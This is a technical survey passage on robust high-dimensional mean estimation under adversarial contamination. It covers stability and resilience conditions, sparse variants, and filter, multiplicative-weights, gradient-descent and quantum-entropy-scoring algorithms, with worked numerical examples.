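The certificate lemma requires a set S to be (ε, δ)-stable, where δ ≥ ε. This means that for every unit vector v and every subset containing at least a 1 − ε fraction of the points in S, the average of v·(x − μ) over the subset is at most δ in absolute value, and the average of (v·(x − μ))² is within δ²/ε of 1. Here 1 is the variance of the clean data in every direction. If the clean data have some other known covariance, a linear change of coordinates first brings the variance to 1.

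The condition has to cover every large subset because the adversary may delete any ε-fraction of the clean points. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to delete 10 points from 1,000, but only a few of them matter in any one direction. Deleting the points at one end moves the mean the most. Deleting the points furthest out on both sides lowers the variance the most, and deleting the points nearest the centre raises it the most. A set that meets the condition for these deletions meets it for all the others.

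The proof of the certificate lemma gave one reason for the tolerance δ²/ε. Another is that it makes the variance condition almost imply the mean condition. Suppose the adversary deletes a fraction ε of S. The second condition holds both for S and for what remains, so in direction v the deleted points can have contributed at most ε + 2δ²/ε to the average square over S. Since δ ≥ ε, this is at most 3δ²/ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their contribution to the average of v·(x − μ) is then at most

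√(ε · 3δ²/ε) = √3 · δ.

If the mean of S is within δ of μ, the variance condition already keeps the mean of every large subset within a constant multiple of δ. A much tighter tolerance would exclude ordinary data. If the most extreme ε-fraction of the points sits at distance δ/ε along v, deleting it moves the mean by about δ and lowers the average square by about δ²/ε.

Requiring δ ≥ ε excludes almost nothing, because a set whose variance stays close to 1 when we delete a fraction ε of its points cannot have δ far below ε. Suppose we delete the points furthest from μ along v. If the average squared distance of the rest from μ along v is still close to 1, some remaining point is at distance about 1 or more, and so is every deleted point. At least half of the deleted points lie on the same side of μ, and deleting only those moves the mean by about ε/2.

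Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) state in *Online Robust Mean Estimation* that essentially every known efficient algorithm that estimates the mean to error δ needs a condition at least as strong as (ε, δ)-stability. They apply this condition to a problem in which n sensors, some of them hijacked, report new coordinates in each of T rounds, and the learner must commit to an estimate after every round. A stable set remains stable when restricted to the coordinates revealed so far, because a unit vector in those coordinates is also a unit vector in the whole space. Running a separate robust estimate in each round would give a total error of order δ√T. Their algorithm reduces this to order δ log T by carrying over evidence against each sensor from round to round.

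### Resilience and the pigeonhole argument

A set S is (σ, ε)-resilient around a point μ if every subset containing at least a 1 − ε fraction of S has a mean within σ of μ, where σ is a distance, not a standard deviation. The first half of stability is therefore (δ, ε)-resilience.

Resilience is enough to recover the mean. Suppose that the learner receives n points, with ε < 1/2, and that the set G of clean points has size (1 − ε)n and is (σ, ε/(1 − ε))-resilient around μ. The learner doesn't know G, but can search for any subset G′ of (1 − ε)n points that is resilient with the same parameters around some point μ′. The search must succeed because G is one such subset.

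Each of G and G′ leaves out εn of the n points, so between them they leave out at most 2εn. They share at least (1 − 2ε)n points, and as a fraction of either set this is

(1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) = 1 − ε/(1 − ε).

The shared points are a large subset of both G and G′. By resilience, their mean is within σ of both μ and μ′. By the triangle inequality, μ′ is within 2σ of μ, so the learner can return μ′.

For instance, if 10 of 1,000 points are bad, G and G′ have 990 points each and share at least 980. Even if G′ contains all ten outliers, they have little effect on its mean, because otherwise deleting them would shift the mean too far for G′ to pass the resilience test.

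For a large Gaussian sample at ε = 0.01, deleting a fraction 0.0101 of the points moves the mean by at most 0.027, so the error is at most 0.054 in any dimension. This bound assumes, as Steinhardt and colleagues do, that the adversary only adds points. If the adversary also deletes clean points, the same proof works as long as the original clean set S is resilient at deletion level 2ε, because the shared points still include at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of S. The bound then rises to about 0.10.

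The triangle inequality is the only property of distance the proof uses, so the proof holds in any norm. Steinhardt and colleagues use this to estimate the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes, with error measured by total variation. If each contributor supplies a batch of k draws and a fraction ε of the contributors are dishonest, the error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)/k). With batches of 100, the error is ten times smaller than with single draws.

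A version of the argument works even when most of the data are bad. If only a fraction α of the points are clean, the adversary can plant shifted copies of the clean set, and the learner cannot tell from the data which copy is the original. The learner can still collect disjoint resilient sets, each with at least αn/2 points, until no more can be found. There are at most 2/α of them, and one must overlap the clean set substantially. With probability at least α/2, choosing one at random gives an estimate whose error is at most 16/α times the clean set's resilience at deletion level α/4.

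The search is impractical as an algorithm because it may have to try every subset of (1 − ε)n points, and testing each one requires looking for its worst deletion. Steinhardt and colleagues present it as an exponential-time method. They value the result because it separates the question of whether the data determine the mean, which resilience settles, from the question of how to find a resilient subset quickly.

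### From resilience to bounded variance

Resilience is easier to check through an equivalent condition on tails. Take a distribution with mean μ and a direction v, and let t be the average of v·(x − μ) over the top ε-fraction of the probability. Deviations from the mean average to zero, so over the remaining 1 − ε they must average −εt/(1 − ε). No other deletion of size ε moves the mean further in that direction. The distribution is therefore (σ, ε)-resilient around its mean exactly when

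t ≤ σ(1 − ε)/ε

in every direction. The top 1% of a Gaussian averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the 0.027 used above. If one knows only that the variance is at most 1, the top 1% can average nearly 10, and σ is about 0.1.

Bounded variance implies resilience, with σ of order √ε. The converse fails, because a few very distant points can make the variance very large while hardly affecting the mean. Steinhardt and colleagues prove a partial converse. If a set is (σ, 1/2)-resilient in Euclidean distance, at least half of its points form a core whose average squared deviation from μ is at most 288σ² in every direction.

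Surprisingly, this bound has no factor of d. Discarding the most extreme points easily reduces the variance in any single direction, but different directions have different extreme points, and in 10,000 dimensions, discarding the worst 1% along each axis in turn could remove the whole set. The theorem shows that deleting a single set of points works for all directions at once. The analogous statement for third moments fails by a factor that grows as a power of d, even for just the d unit vectors along the axes.

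The proof treats the problem as a game. One player chooses which points to keep, and an opponent then picks the direction in which the kept points vary most. If the first player may keep points fractionally, a minimax theorem lets the opponent move first without changing the outcome. The opponent must now commit to a collection of vectors v₁, …, vₘ whose squared lengths add up to at most 1. Measuring x from μ, define its combined size as

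√(Σⱼ (vⱼ·x)²).

The first player keeps the points of smallest combined size. This is enough if the average combined size is of order σ, since at least half the points have combined size at most twice the average. To bound the average, we attach a random sign sⱼ to each vⱼ. By Khintchine's inequality, the combined size of x is at most √2 times the average of |Σⱼ sⱼ(vⱼ·x)| over the signs. That sum is the dot product of x with the single vector Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ, whose average squared length is at most 1. Resilience at level 1/2 keeps the average absolute deviation below 3σ in any single direction, so the average combined size is at most 3√2 · σ.

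A core of half the points discards more data than necessary when ε is small. Steinhardt and colleagues also show how large the core's variance can be when only a fraction ε of the points may be removed. For data with bounded r-th moments, the variance is bounded by a constant if r > 2, but can grow like log(1/ε) if r = 2 and like (1/ε)^(2/r − 1) if r is between 1 and 2.

The core makes fast algorithms possible. If a (1 − ε)-fraction of the points has variance at most σ₀² in every direction and ε ≤ 1/4, Steinhardt and colleagues recover the mean in polynomial time to within order σ₀√ε. For well-behaved data, this guarantee is much weaker than the one from resilience. For Gaussian data at ε = 0.0001, the exponential-time search errs by at most about 0.0008, while √ε is 0.01.

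A learner that assumes only resilience doesn't know the clean variance, so if that variance is low, outliers can add to it and still pass a variance check. Stability also requires the clean variance to be within δ²/ε of 1. With that extra assumption, a fast algorithm can reach an error of order δ, which is well below √ε when the tails are light.

### Which data are stable

*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) gives a formula that covers most cases for a distribution, as opposed to a finite sample. It extends resilience to second moments by requiring two quantities to be at most ρ after any deletion of a fraction η of the distribution: the squared shift of the mean divided by η, and the change in the second-moment matrix, both measured relative to the clean covariance. The mean then moves by at most √(ηρ) and the variance by at most ρ. With δ = √(ηρ), these bounds are the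 two tolerances of stability, δ and δ²/η.

The paper derives ρ from the tails. Suppose the variance is 1 and, for some constant κ and growth function ψ, the average of ψ((v·(x − μ))²/κ²) is at most 1 in every direction v. Then ρ = 4κ²η · ψ⁻¹(1/η), provided this is below roughly 1/3. Bounded k-th moments correspond to ψ(t) = t^(k/2), which gives δ = 2κη^(1 − 1/k). For sub-Gaussian tails, ψ is exponential, so ψ⁻¹ is logarithmic and δ is of order η√log(1/η).

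A finite sample adds random error, and Diakonikolas and Kane sketch how to control it in the sub-Gaussian case. They first fix a direction v. The worst deletions along v move the mean by order ε√log(1/ε) and reduce the average square by order ε log(1/ε). In a large enough sample, the observed tails are close enough to the true ones for both bounds to hold with high probability.

The proof must still cover all of the infinitely many directions at once. A standard argument uses a collection of about 9^d unit vectors such that every direction is within distance 1/4 of one of them. For any fixed subset of the points, the largest error over all directions is at most twice the largest error over this collection. The chance that a given direction fails must then be well below 9^(−d). With n points this chance is about e^(−cnε²) for some constant c, so n must be of order d/ε².

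The table gives the resulting rates, from Diakonikolas and Kane. The numbers are for ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, with constant factors set to 1.

| Clean data | δ | Sample size | δ at ε = 0.01 | Variance tolerance δ²/ε | Points for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, identity covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 0.021 | 0.046 | 100 million |
| Bounded k-th moments, identity covariance (numbers for k = 4) | ε^(1 − 1/k) | d/ε^(2 − 2/k) | 0.032 | 0.10 | 10 million |
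| Covariance at most the identity | √ε | d/ε, up to logarithms | 0.10 | 1 | 1 million |

Except for Gaussian data, each δ matches the unavoidable error for its class up to a constant, so no other condition could guarantee a much smaller error for these classes. For Gaussian data, the unavoidable error is of order ε, and the δ in the first row is larger by a factor of √log(1/ε). Sub-exponential tails, which are heavier than a Gaussian's but still fall off exponentially, give an error of order ε log(1/ε), or 0.046 here.

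Data with heavier tails need fewer points because δ is larger for them. The mean of n clean points misses μ by about √(d/n), and the sample is large enough once this error is at most δ, which takes about d/δ² points.

These sample sizes are modest compared with what it takes to estimate the higher moments themselves. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the observed k-th moments settle down in every direction only after about d^(k/2) samples. For k = 6 and d = 10,000 that is a trillion points, while the formula in the table gives about 20 million. (Their own covering argument needed d^1.5/ε + d/ε² points, and they suspected that the first term was too large.)

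### Data with only a bounded covariance

The last row of the table hides two complications.

When δ = √ε, the variance tolerance δ²/ε equals 1, so the lower bound on the variance of a large subset is 1 − 1 = 0, which holds for any data. The proof of the certificate lemma relied on this lower bound, so one might expect the lemma to fail.

It still holds. Replace the inliers' variance in that proof by zero. With D again the gap between the inliers' mean and the outliers' mean, and 1 + λ the largest variance in the corrupted data, what remains is

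ε(1 − ε)|D|² ≤ 1 + λ.

The outliers therefore shift the mean by at most ε|D| ≤ √(2ε(1 + λ)), and the total error is at most δ + √(2ε(1 + λ)). This is still of order δ + √(ελ), because δ is of order √ε. The adversary can now add a full unit of variance without detection, but this lets it shift the mean by only about √ε, and no estimator can avoid an error of that size for this class. At ε = 0.01 and λ = 0, the bound is 0.24.

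Without the lower bound, stability is much easier to verify. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, show that checking the whole set is enough. If its mean is within δ of μ and its second-moment matrix about μ is within δ²/ε of the identity, the set is stable at a deletion level of order ε, with a stability parameter of order δ + √ε in place of δ. Deleting an ε fraction of the points can raise an average square by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε), and Cauchy–Schwarz limits how far the deletion can move the mean.

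The second complication is that a heavy-tailed sample is often not stable even before the adversary corrupts it. Suppose the clean data have variance 1/2 in every direction, except that about one point in a million lies 70,700 from μ in a random direction. In 10,000 dimensions these rare points add another 1/2 to the variance in every direction, so the true covariance is the identity. A sample of a million points contains at least one of them with probability 63%. One such point raises the sample's second moment in its own direction by 5,000, but stability with δ of order √ε allows only a constant increase.

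Removing the rare points leaves a set with variance 1/2 in every direction, which meets the condition easily. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, for every distribution with bounded covariance, all but a small fraction ε′ of the sample forms a stable set with high probability, where ε′ is of order ε plus a term that shrinks as n grows. The algorithm does not need to change, because it does not depend on being told which points are clean. The analysis can count the removed clean points as outliers, which makes ε slightly larger. Steinhardt and colleagues had used the same approach in 2017. They proved that if a distribution is resilient, a (1 − ε)-fraction of the sample is also resilient, and remarked that the restriction to a subset seemed necessary.

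It is harder to determine how small δ can be when the probability of failure must also be very small. Researchers worked on this question until November 2026, when *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) proved stability with the optimal sub-Gaussian rate.

### A sparse version

Researchers have adapted the definition to problems with more structure by changing which directions it covers. Suppose that at most k of the d coordinates of μ are nonzero, but their positions are unknown. An estimate then only needs to be accurate along k-sparse directions, which are unit vectors with at most k nonzero coordinates. The largest value of v·x over these directions v is a norm of x, equal to the Euclidean length of the vector formed by the k coordinates of x that are largest in absolute value. Setting all but the k largest coordinates of an estimate to zero, again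 by absolute value, gives a new estimate whose Euclidean error is at most √6 times the original estimate's error in this norm.

Checking fewer directions takes fewer samples. Pensia (2024) explains in *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation* that there are at most d^k ways to choose k coordinates, so k log d replaces d in the covering argument and about k log d/ε² points suffice. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 900,000 points instead of 100 million. The naive alternative, taking the median in each coordinate, still has an error of order ε√k.

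But the top eigenvector no longer solves the problem. Finding the k-sparse direction of largest variance is NP-hard in general, even approximately. Efficient methods therefore use a larger set that is easier to search, made up of all positive semidefinite matrices A with trace 1 whose entries have absolute values summing to at most k. This set contains vvᵀ for every k-sparse unit vector v, so if no A in the set reveals excess variance, no k-sparse direction does either.

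The clean data must now satisfy the condition for every A in the larger set. This stronger requirement takes about k² log d/ε² points, or 9 million in the example. Theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can succeed with a smaller power of k.

*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (Iakovidis and Pensia, 2026) uses two separate tolerances in the corresponding definition. In every subset that keeps at least a 1 − 10ε fraction of the points, the mean must be within γ of μ in the sparse norm. The subset's second-moment matrix must be within Γ of the identity, measured both by every A in the larger set and along every ℓ-sparse direction, for some ℓ ≥ k. For sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, γ is of order ε√log(1/ε) and Γ is of order ε log(1/ε), the same orders as δ and δ²/ε in the ordinary case.

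Iakovidis and Pensia's paper also gives the first correct proof that sub-Gaussian samples are stable in this sense. Earlier proofs had applied the Hanson-Wright inequality to distributions it doesn't cover, so the result had been established only for Gaussian data.

The algorithms have also become faster. Methods that search the larger set by general-purpose convex optimisation take at least d⁴ steps, or 10¹⁶ for d = 10,000. For Gaussian data, faster methods needed about d² steps, which is the time it takes to write down the covariance matrix. Pensia's 2024 algorithm avoids writing it down by using a fast method for finding pairs of correlated coordinates. If many pairs are correlated, the algorithm uses them to find outliers and remove them. If only a few are, only those coordinates are suspect, and the algorithm can use the ordinary average for the rest. The running time grows like d^(1.62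 + 3/q) for a parameter q that the user picks, but the bound on the sample size grows like (k/ε)^(2q) log d. The running time is below d² only when q is at least 8, and the bound then exceeds 10⁴⁸ points in the running example, so the result is theoretical for now.

The 2026 algorithm of Iakovidis and Pensia takes about d² steps, multiplied by k^(O(log k)) and a power of 1/ε, and works for all sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance given about k² log d/ε² points. They also treat heavier-tailed data, assuming a bounded covariance and a bounded fourth moment in each coordinate. The error is then of order √ε, but the sample size rises to k⁴ log d/ε, whereas a slower algorithm from 2022 needs a factor of only k². The sample size is larger because, when their fast search finds excess variance, it may return a direction with up to order k² nonzero coordinates, so the clean data have to be stable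 at that level of sparsity.

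## 2016 to 2020: algorithms that need only stability

When corrupted data fail the variance check, an algorithm has to discount some of the points and check again. It gives each point x of T a weight W(x), with the weights summing to 1, and computes the weighted mean and covariance. No weight may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), which keeps the algorithm from discarding too much of the data. With 10,000 points and ε = 0.01, this cap is 1/9,900. Dropping any 100 points and weighting the rest equally gives each remaining point a weight of exactly 1/9,900, and every other allowed weighting is an average of weightings of this kind.

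One allowed weighting, W*, puts equal weight on all the inliers. By stability, its variance is at most 1 + δ²/ε in every direction. The learner cannot compute W* but doesn't need to, because every allowed weighting is close to the clean data. An inlier's weight can exceed its original 1/n by at most ε/((1 − ε)n), and the εn outliers can have total weight at most ε/(1 − ε). An allowed weighting is therefore within total-variation distance 2ε/(1 − ε), or less than 3ε, of equal weights on S. If S is stable at level 3ε, the certificate lemma applies to every allowed weighting, with the weighted mean and covariance in place of the ordinary ones.

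The task is therefore to find any allowed weighting that has no direction of large variance. W* is one, with excess variance λ = δ²/ε, and the lemma gives an error of order δ for any allowed weighting with this λ.

### Almost a convex program

A search problem is convex if the average of two acceptable solutions is always acceptable. Computers can usually solve such problems efficiently. The caps on the weights are convex, but the variance condition isn't. Two weightings can each have a small variance while their average has a large one, because averaging them adds the spread between their means. If the algorithm could measure deviations from the true mean μ, the condition would be linear in the weights and therefore convex, but μ is what the algorithm is trying to estimate. Diakonikolas and Kane call their method for handling this problem "unknown convex programming".

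Suppose that the current weighting W has variance 1 + λ along its worst direction v, with λ much larger than δ²/ε. Fix the centre at the current mean μ_W, and for any other weighting Y define

L(Y) = Σ Y(x) · (v·(x − μ_W))².

With the centre fixed, L is linear in Y. At the current weighting W, it equals the variance along v, so L(W) = 1 + λ. At W*, it equals the inliers' variance along v plus the squared gap between the two means along v. The certificate lemma bounds this gap by order √(ελ), so L(W*) is at most 1 + O(δ²/ε + ελ), which is less than 1 + λ. The bad direction v therefore gives a hyperplane that separates W from W*.

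For example, suppose 9,900 of 10,000 points have standard normal positions along v and the other 100 are outliers at 100. Under equal weights, the mean is 1 and L is 99.99. The inliers' average squared distance from 1 is 2, so L(W*) = 2. Any level between 2 and 99.99 separates the two weightings.

The ellipsoid algorithm uses such hyperplanes to search for an acceptable weighting. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the acceptable weightings, tests the centre, and, if the centre fails, cuts away the part on the wrong side of the hyperplane. Each cut leaves a small neighbourhood of W* intact, which limits how far the ellipsoid can shrink, so the algorithm must test an acceptable weighting within polynomially many cuts. This proves that stability alone is enough for a polynomial-time algorithm with error of order δ. The method is very slow, though, and even describing the ellipsoid for a million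 points takes a matrix with a trillion entries.

### The filter

The filter uses the bad direction more directly, by removing points that lie far out along it.

```
repeat:
    m, Σ  ← mean and covariance of T
    v, ν  ← top eigenvector of Σ and its eigenvalue
    if ν ≤ 1 + λ: return m
    give each x in T a score f(x) ≥ 0, using v·(x − m)
    remove each x with probability f(x) / (largest score)
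```

A filter inevitably removes some inliers, but it works as long as it removes at least as many outliers. Versions of the filter differ in how they score points to ensure this.

The basic filter gives a score of 1 to every point beyond some cut-off and 0 to the rest. Choosing the cut-off requires a tail condition in addition to stability: in every direction and for every t > 0, at most a fraction e^(−t²/2) of the clean points lie more than 2t + 2 from μ. Only an exponentially large sample satisfies this exactly, but a polynomial number of points is enough if a tiny slack is added to the bound. The filter looks for a t at which the fraction of corrupted data beyond the cut-off is more than four times e^(−t²/2), after widening the cut-off by order √(ελ) to allow for the small difference between m and μ. Fewer than a third of the points beyond that cut-off can be inliers.

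Such a t must exist whenever the variance check fails. Stability limits how much the inliers contribute to the variance, so the outliers must contribute at least λ/3. If no t violated the bound, nearly all the outliers would lie within order √log(1/ε) of the mean and could contribute only order ε log(1/ε), which is less than λ/3.

With these constants, the basic filter is conservative. At ε = 0.01, a cluster containing all the outliers triggers a cut only if 4e^(−t²/2) is below 0.01, so t must exceed 3.46 and the cluster must lie more than 8.9 standard deviations out.

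Diakonikolas and Kane's universal filter needs no tail condition. It starts from the squared projections g(x) = (v·(x − m))², whose average over T is the variance along v. It gives the εn points with the largest g a score of g(x) and all other points a score of zero. The claim is that inliers then account for at most half of the total score.

To prove this, suppose the variance along v is 1 + λ with λ ≥ 8δ²/ε. Over all of T, the values of g add up to n(1 + λ). Stability caps the inliers' part at about n(1 + δ²/ε), so even after small corrections for the error in m, the outliers' part is at least

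(2/3)λn ≥ (16/3) · nδ²/ε.

There are at most εn outliers, so the εn largest values of g add up to at least this much. Some of those values may belong to inliers, but these inliers make up at most an ε-fraction of S. Stability keeps the average square over S within δ²/ε of 1 both before and after they are deleted, so they contribute at most about 2nδ²/ε, which is less than half of the total. This step requires the upper bound on the inliers' variance, which the certificate lemma did not use.

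### Random removal and reweighting

Since inliers account for at most half of the score, each round removes, in expectation, at most as many inliers as outliers. This bound holds only on average, so several unlucky rounds could still remove too many inliers.

Let D be the number of outliers still in T plus the number of inliers removed so far. D starts at no more than εn, is never negative, and never rises in expectation from one round to the next. It is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, so with probability at least 2/3 it stays below 3εn throughout, and T always keeps at least a fraction 1 − 4ε of S. Each round removes the point with the highest score, so the loop must end. If S is stable at level 4ε, the certificate lemma then bounds the error of the final mean.

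The proof doesn't require independent removals. With independent removals, the chance of losing more than 3εn inliers falls exponentially in εn. An implementer can instead draw one random threshold between zero and the largest score and remove every point that scores above it. This makes the outcome more variable, which Diakonikolas and Kane think may be an advantage. The expected value of D cannot rise, so any chance of an unusually bad result has to come with a chance of an unusually good one. They report that on real datasets with a constant fraction of planted outliers, randomised filters typically finish within a few rounds.

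A third version multiplies each point's weight by 1 − f(x)/(largest score) instead of removing points. In each round the inliers lose no more total weight than the outliers do. The outliers start with a total weight of at most ε, so the inliers never lose more than ε, and this bound is deterministic. The method can be slow, because each round is guaranteed only to bring one weight to zero. The loop may therefore run for about εn rounds, which is a million for a hundred million points at ε = 0.01.

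### One round on 10,000 points

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 points are outliers at distance 100, and the mean of all the points along v is 1. Each outlier has g = 99² = 9,801. The inliers' g averages 2, because their variance along v is 1 and the centre is off by 1.

If the filter uses g as the score for every point, it removes each outlier with probability 1 and a typical inlier with probability 2/9,801, or about 0.02%. The inliers' scores add up to 19,800, so it removes 19,800/9,801 ≈ 2 inliers on average. If it scores only the top 1% of points, which are the 100 outliers, it removes no inliers. In both cases, the new mean is 0 and the new variance is 1, apart from sampling error.

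The cut-off matters when the outliers are closer, though it seems to add little here. At distance 10, the outliers shift the mean to 0.1 and raise the variance to 1.98. Each outlier has g = 9.9² = 98, and the inliers' total is still about 10,000. Without the cut-off, the filter therefore removes 102 inliers along with the 100 outliers.

| Outliers at | Mean and variance before | Inliers lost, no cut-off | Inliers lost, top 1% only | Mean and variance after (no cut-off) | Mean and variance after (top 1% only) |
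|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00, 99.99 | 2 | 0 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10, 1.98 | 102 | 0 | 0.00, 0.98 | 0.00, 1.00 |

The filter removes more inliers per outlier as the excess variance shrinks. If the variance is only 1.05, the inliers account for 0.99 of it and the outliers for 0.06, so the filter would remove about 16 inliers for every outlier. An adversary who spread the outliers over many directions could make this happen repeatedly, until the filter had removed about a sixth of the clean data.

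An exercise in *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* gives an alternative to counting the top ε-fraction. In this version, the filter measures distances from a robust centre, such as the median of the projections, and ignores every point whose distance is below a constant multiple of δ/ε.

Data with only a bounded covariance need no cut-off. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives a filter for this case. The clean variance is at most 1 before sampling error, and the filter acts only when the largest variance exceeds 9. It draws a random number Z between 0 and 1, with density 2z, and removes every point further out along v than Z times the largest distance. It therefore removes a point at a fraction r of the largest distance with probability r², which is equivalent to using g as the score. When the variance exceeds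 9, the inliers account for at most a quarter of the total score, so on average at least three of every four points removed are outliers.

### Multiplicative weights and regret

Each of these filters had its own proof. In *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020) replace large parts of these proofs with a standard theorem about repeated decisions.

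The algorithm starts from equal weights. In each round it computes the weighted mean m and an approximate top eigenvector v, and gives every point x the penalty (v·(x − m))². It then multiplies each weight by 1 − penalty/(2ρ), where ρ is at least as large as any penalty, and adjusts the weights to respect the cap. The weighted average penalty in a round is the variance along v, which is close to the largest variance in any direction.

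The algorithm's regret is the extra penalty it pays in total, compared with keeping one fixed weighting throughout. For this update rule, the standard theorem says that

total penalty ≤ 1.5 × (total penalty of the fixed weighting) + 2ρ · KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the fixed weighting is from the equal weights at the start.

Let the fixed weighting be W*, and suppose the inliers' variance is at most B in every direction. The loss of W* is at most B per round, plus a small term for the error in m. Its divergence from equal weights is log(1/(1 − ε)), or about ε. After dividing by the number of rounds N, the average of the largest variances is at most a constant times B, plus 2ρε/N. Once N is of order ρε/B, the last term is also at most of order B, so the largest variance was at most of order B in at least one round. The algorithm returns the mean from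 the best round. Removing obviously distant points beforehand keeps ρ to order dB/ε, which makes N of order d.

Hopkins and colleagues prove that the final variance is at most 60B for ε up to 1/10. This is optimal up to constants, but the constants are large. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the earlier bound for bounded-covariance data, δ + √(2ε(1 + λ)), is about 1.2, while the unavoidable error is of order 0.1. The proof shows how the error scales but gives little indication of the accuracy to expect on a given dataset.

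### Gradient descent on the largest variance

Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Soltanolkotabi showed in 2020 that even plain gradient descent works. Each iteration takes a small step in the weights to reduce the largest variance, then moves to the nearest allowed weighting.

Gradient descent also uses the filter's scores. Raising the weight of x increases the variance along v at the rate (v·(x − m))², which is the score g(x), minus a constant. The constant is the same for every point, so it cancels because the weights must add up to 1. Gradient descent therefore subtracts a multiple of g(x) from each weight, whereas the multiplicative method shrinks each weight by a proportion that depends on g(x).

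The problem isn't convex, but according to *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, Cheng and colleagues proved that the descent can't get stuck at a bad weighting. If no small step can noticeably improve a weighting, that weighting gives an accurate mean, at least for ε below one third.

However, the proven upper bounds on the number of gradient descent steps are very large. Cheng and colleagues' bound is of order n²d⁴, up to logarithmic factors, and Hopkins and colleagues reduce it to order nd² for constant ε by the same regret argument. For a million points in 10,000 dimensions, these bounds are 10²⁸ and 10¹⁴ steps, compared with about 10,000 rounds for multiplicative weights. Gradient descent may need far fewer steps in practice.

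### Near-linear time

Each round of these methods takes little computation. The algorithm can find the top eigenvector by starting from a random vector and repeatedly multiplying it by the covariance matrix. It doesn't need to compute the matrix itself, because it can multiply the vector by the data matrix and then by its transpose. Each multiplication takes about nd operations, roughly as many as reading the data.

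A filter that examines one direction per round can be slow because it may need d rounds, for a total of nd² operations. When the clean data have only a bounded covariance, clean points can lie as far as about √(d/ε) from the mean, so an adversary can plant a fraction ε/d of the sample at about this distance along each of d perpendicular axes. These planted points add a constant to the variance along every axis, and the filter may have to handle the axes one at a time.

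Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, score each point in many directions at once. They use

score(x) = (x − m)ᵀ U (x − m), where U = exp(αΣ) / trace exp(αΣ).

This is a weighted average of the squared projections onto the eigenvectors of Σ, in which an eigenvector with variance s has weight proportional to e^(αs). When α = 0, all directions have equal weight and the score is the squared distance from m divided by d. As α grows, the score approaches the filter's g, which uses only the top eigenvector. For values in between, U best balances favoring high-variance directions against spreading the weight over many directions, with the spread measured by an entropy from quantum physics.

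The proof again uses a regret bound, but now the repeated decision is how to spread attention over directions. Let M₀ be the covariance at the start of a phase. In each round the algorithm picks U from the covariances seen so far in the phase, and reduces the weights of high-scoring points until their average score is at most a third of the largest eigenvalue of M₀. The covariance only shrinks as weights fall, so its final largest eigenvalue is at most the average over the phase. After N rounds, the regret bound limits this to

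(2/3 + (log d)/N) × (largest eigenvalue of M₀).

With N = 20 log d rounds, or about 184 when d = 10,000, the phase reduces the largest variance by at least a quarter. It takes on the order of log d phases to bring the variance down to a constant, so the total is on the order of (log d)² rounds. The algorithm uses random low-dimensional sketches of U to estimate every score to within about 1%, which keeps each round near nd operations because it never has to build U itself.

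An earlier method by Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge used fast solvers for semidefinite programs, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, and took about nd/ε⁶ operations. That is nearly linear in the size of the data when ε is fixed, but at ε = 0.01 the factor 1/ε⁶ is 10¹², which makes the method slower than the ordinary filter unless d exceeds a trillion. The table compares the proven running times for a million points in 10,000 dimensions at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

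| Method | Rounds | Total time | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative-weights filter | d | nd² | 10¹⁴ |
| Gradient descent | nd²/ε² | n²d³/ε² | 10²⁸ |
| Fast semidefinite programming | | nd/ε⁶ | 10²² |
| Quantum entropy scores | (log d)² | nd | 10¹⁰ |

These methods require a value for ε and the scale of the clean variance in advance. Dong and colleagues point out that any upper bound on ε will do for their bounded-covariance algorithm, although the error then depends on the bound instead of the true fraction. The scale of the clean variance determines how much of the observed variance counts as excess. For bounded-covariance data, an upper bound on that scale is enough. The smaller error of order ε√log(1/ε) for sub-Gaussian data requires the clean covariance itself, so that the algorithm can detect an excess of a few per cent. The basic filter also requires the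 shape of the tails. Most of the proofs assume that ε is below about a tenth, though modified filters tolerate any fraction below one half.

For Gaussian data, a more elaborate filter from 2018 removes the remaining factor √log(1/ε) if the adversary can only add points. As Diakonikolas and Kane describe it, the algorithm keeps filtering while the variance exceeds 1 by order ε in many directions. Once only a few such directions are left, it uses the average of the remaining points in all other directions and estimates the mean in those few by brute force.

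Dong and colleagues tested their scores for detecting outliers. They used synthetic data in 128 dimensions, word vectors from a Sherlock Holmes novel mixed with vectors from Wikipedia articles, and about 5,000 small photographs, of which about 500 had artificial dead pixels. In the synthetic plots, a fifth of the points were outliers. With α = 4, the new scores usually separated outliers from inliers better than either the distance from the mean or the top eigenvector alone. On the synthetic data, the advantage over the top eigenvector grew with the number of outlier directions. Dong and colleagues first rescaled the real data using a separate clean sample, which someone with a poisoned dataset may not have.

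### The 2017 experiments

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, whose first version appeared in 2017, was an early test of the filter in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that in many realistic cases the original filter removed no outliers because its thresholds were too conservative. They changed it to measure distances along v from the median of the projections instead of the mean, and they tuned the tail bound by trial and error until the filter removed between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points. The tuning greatly improved accuracy, but it requires a reasonable value for ε.

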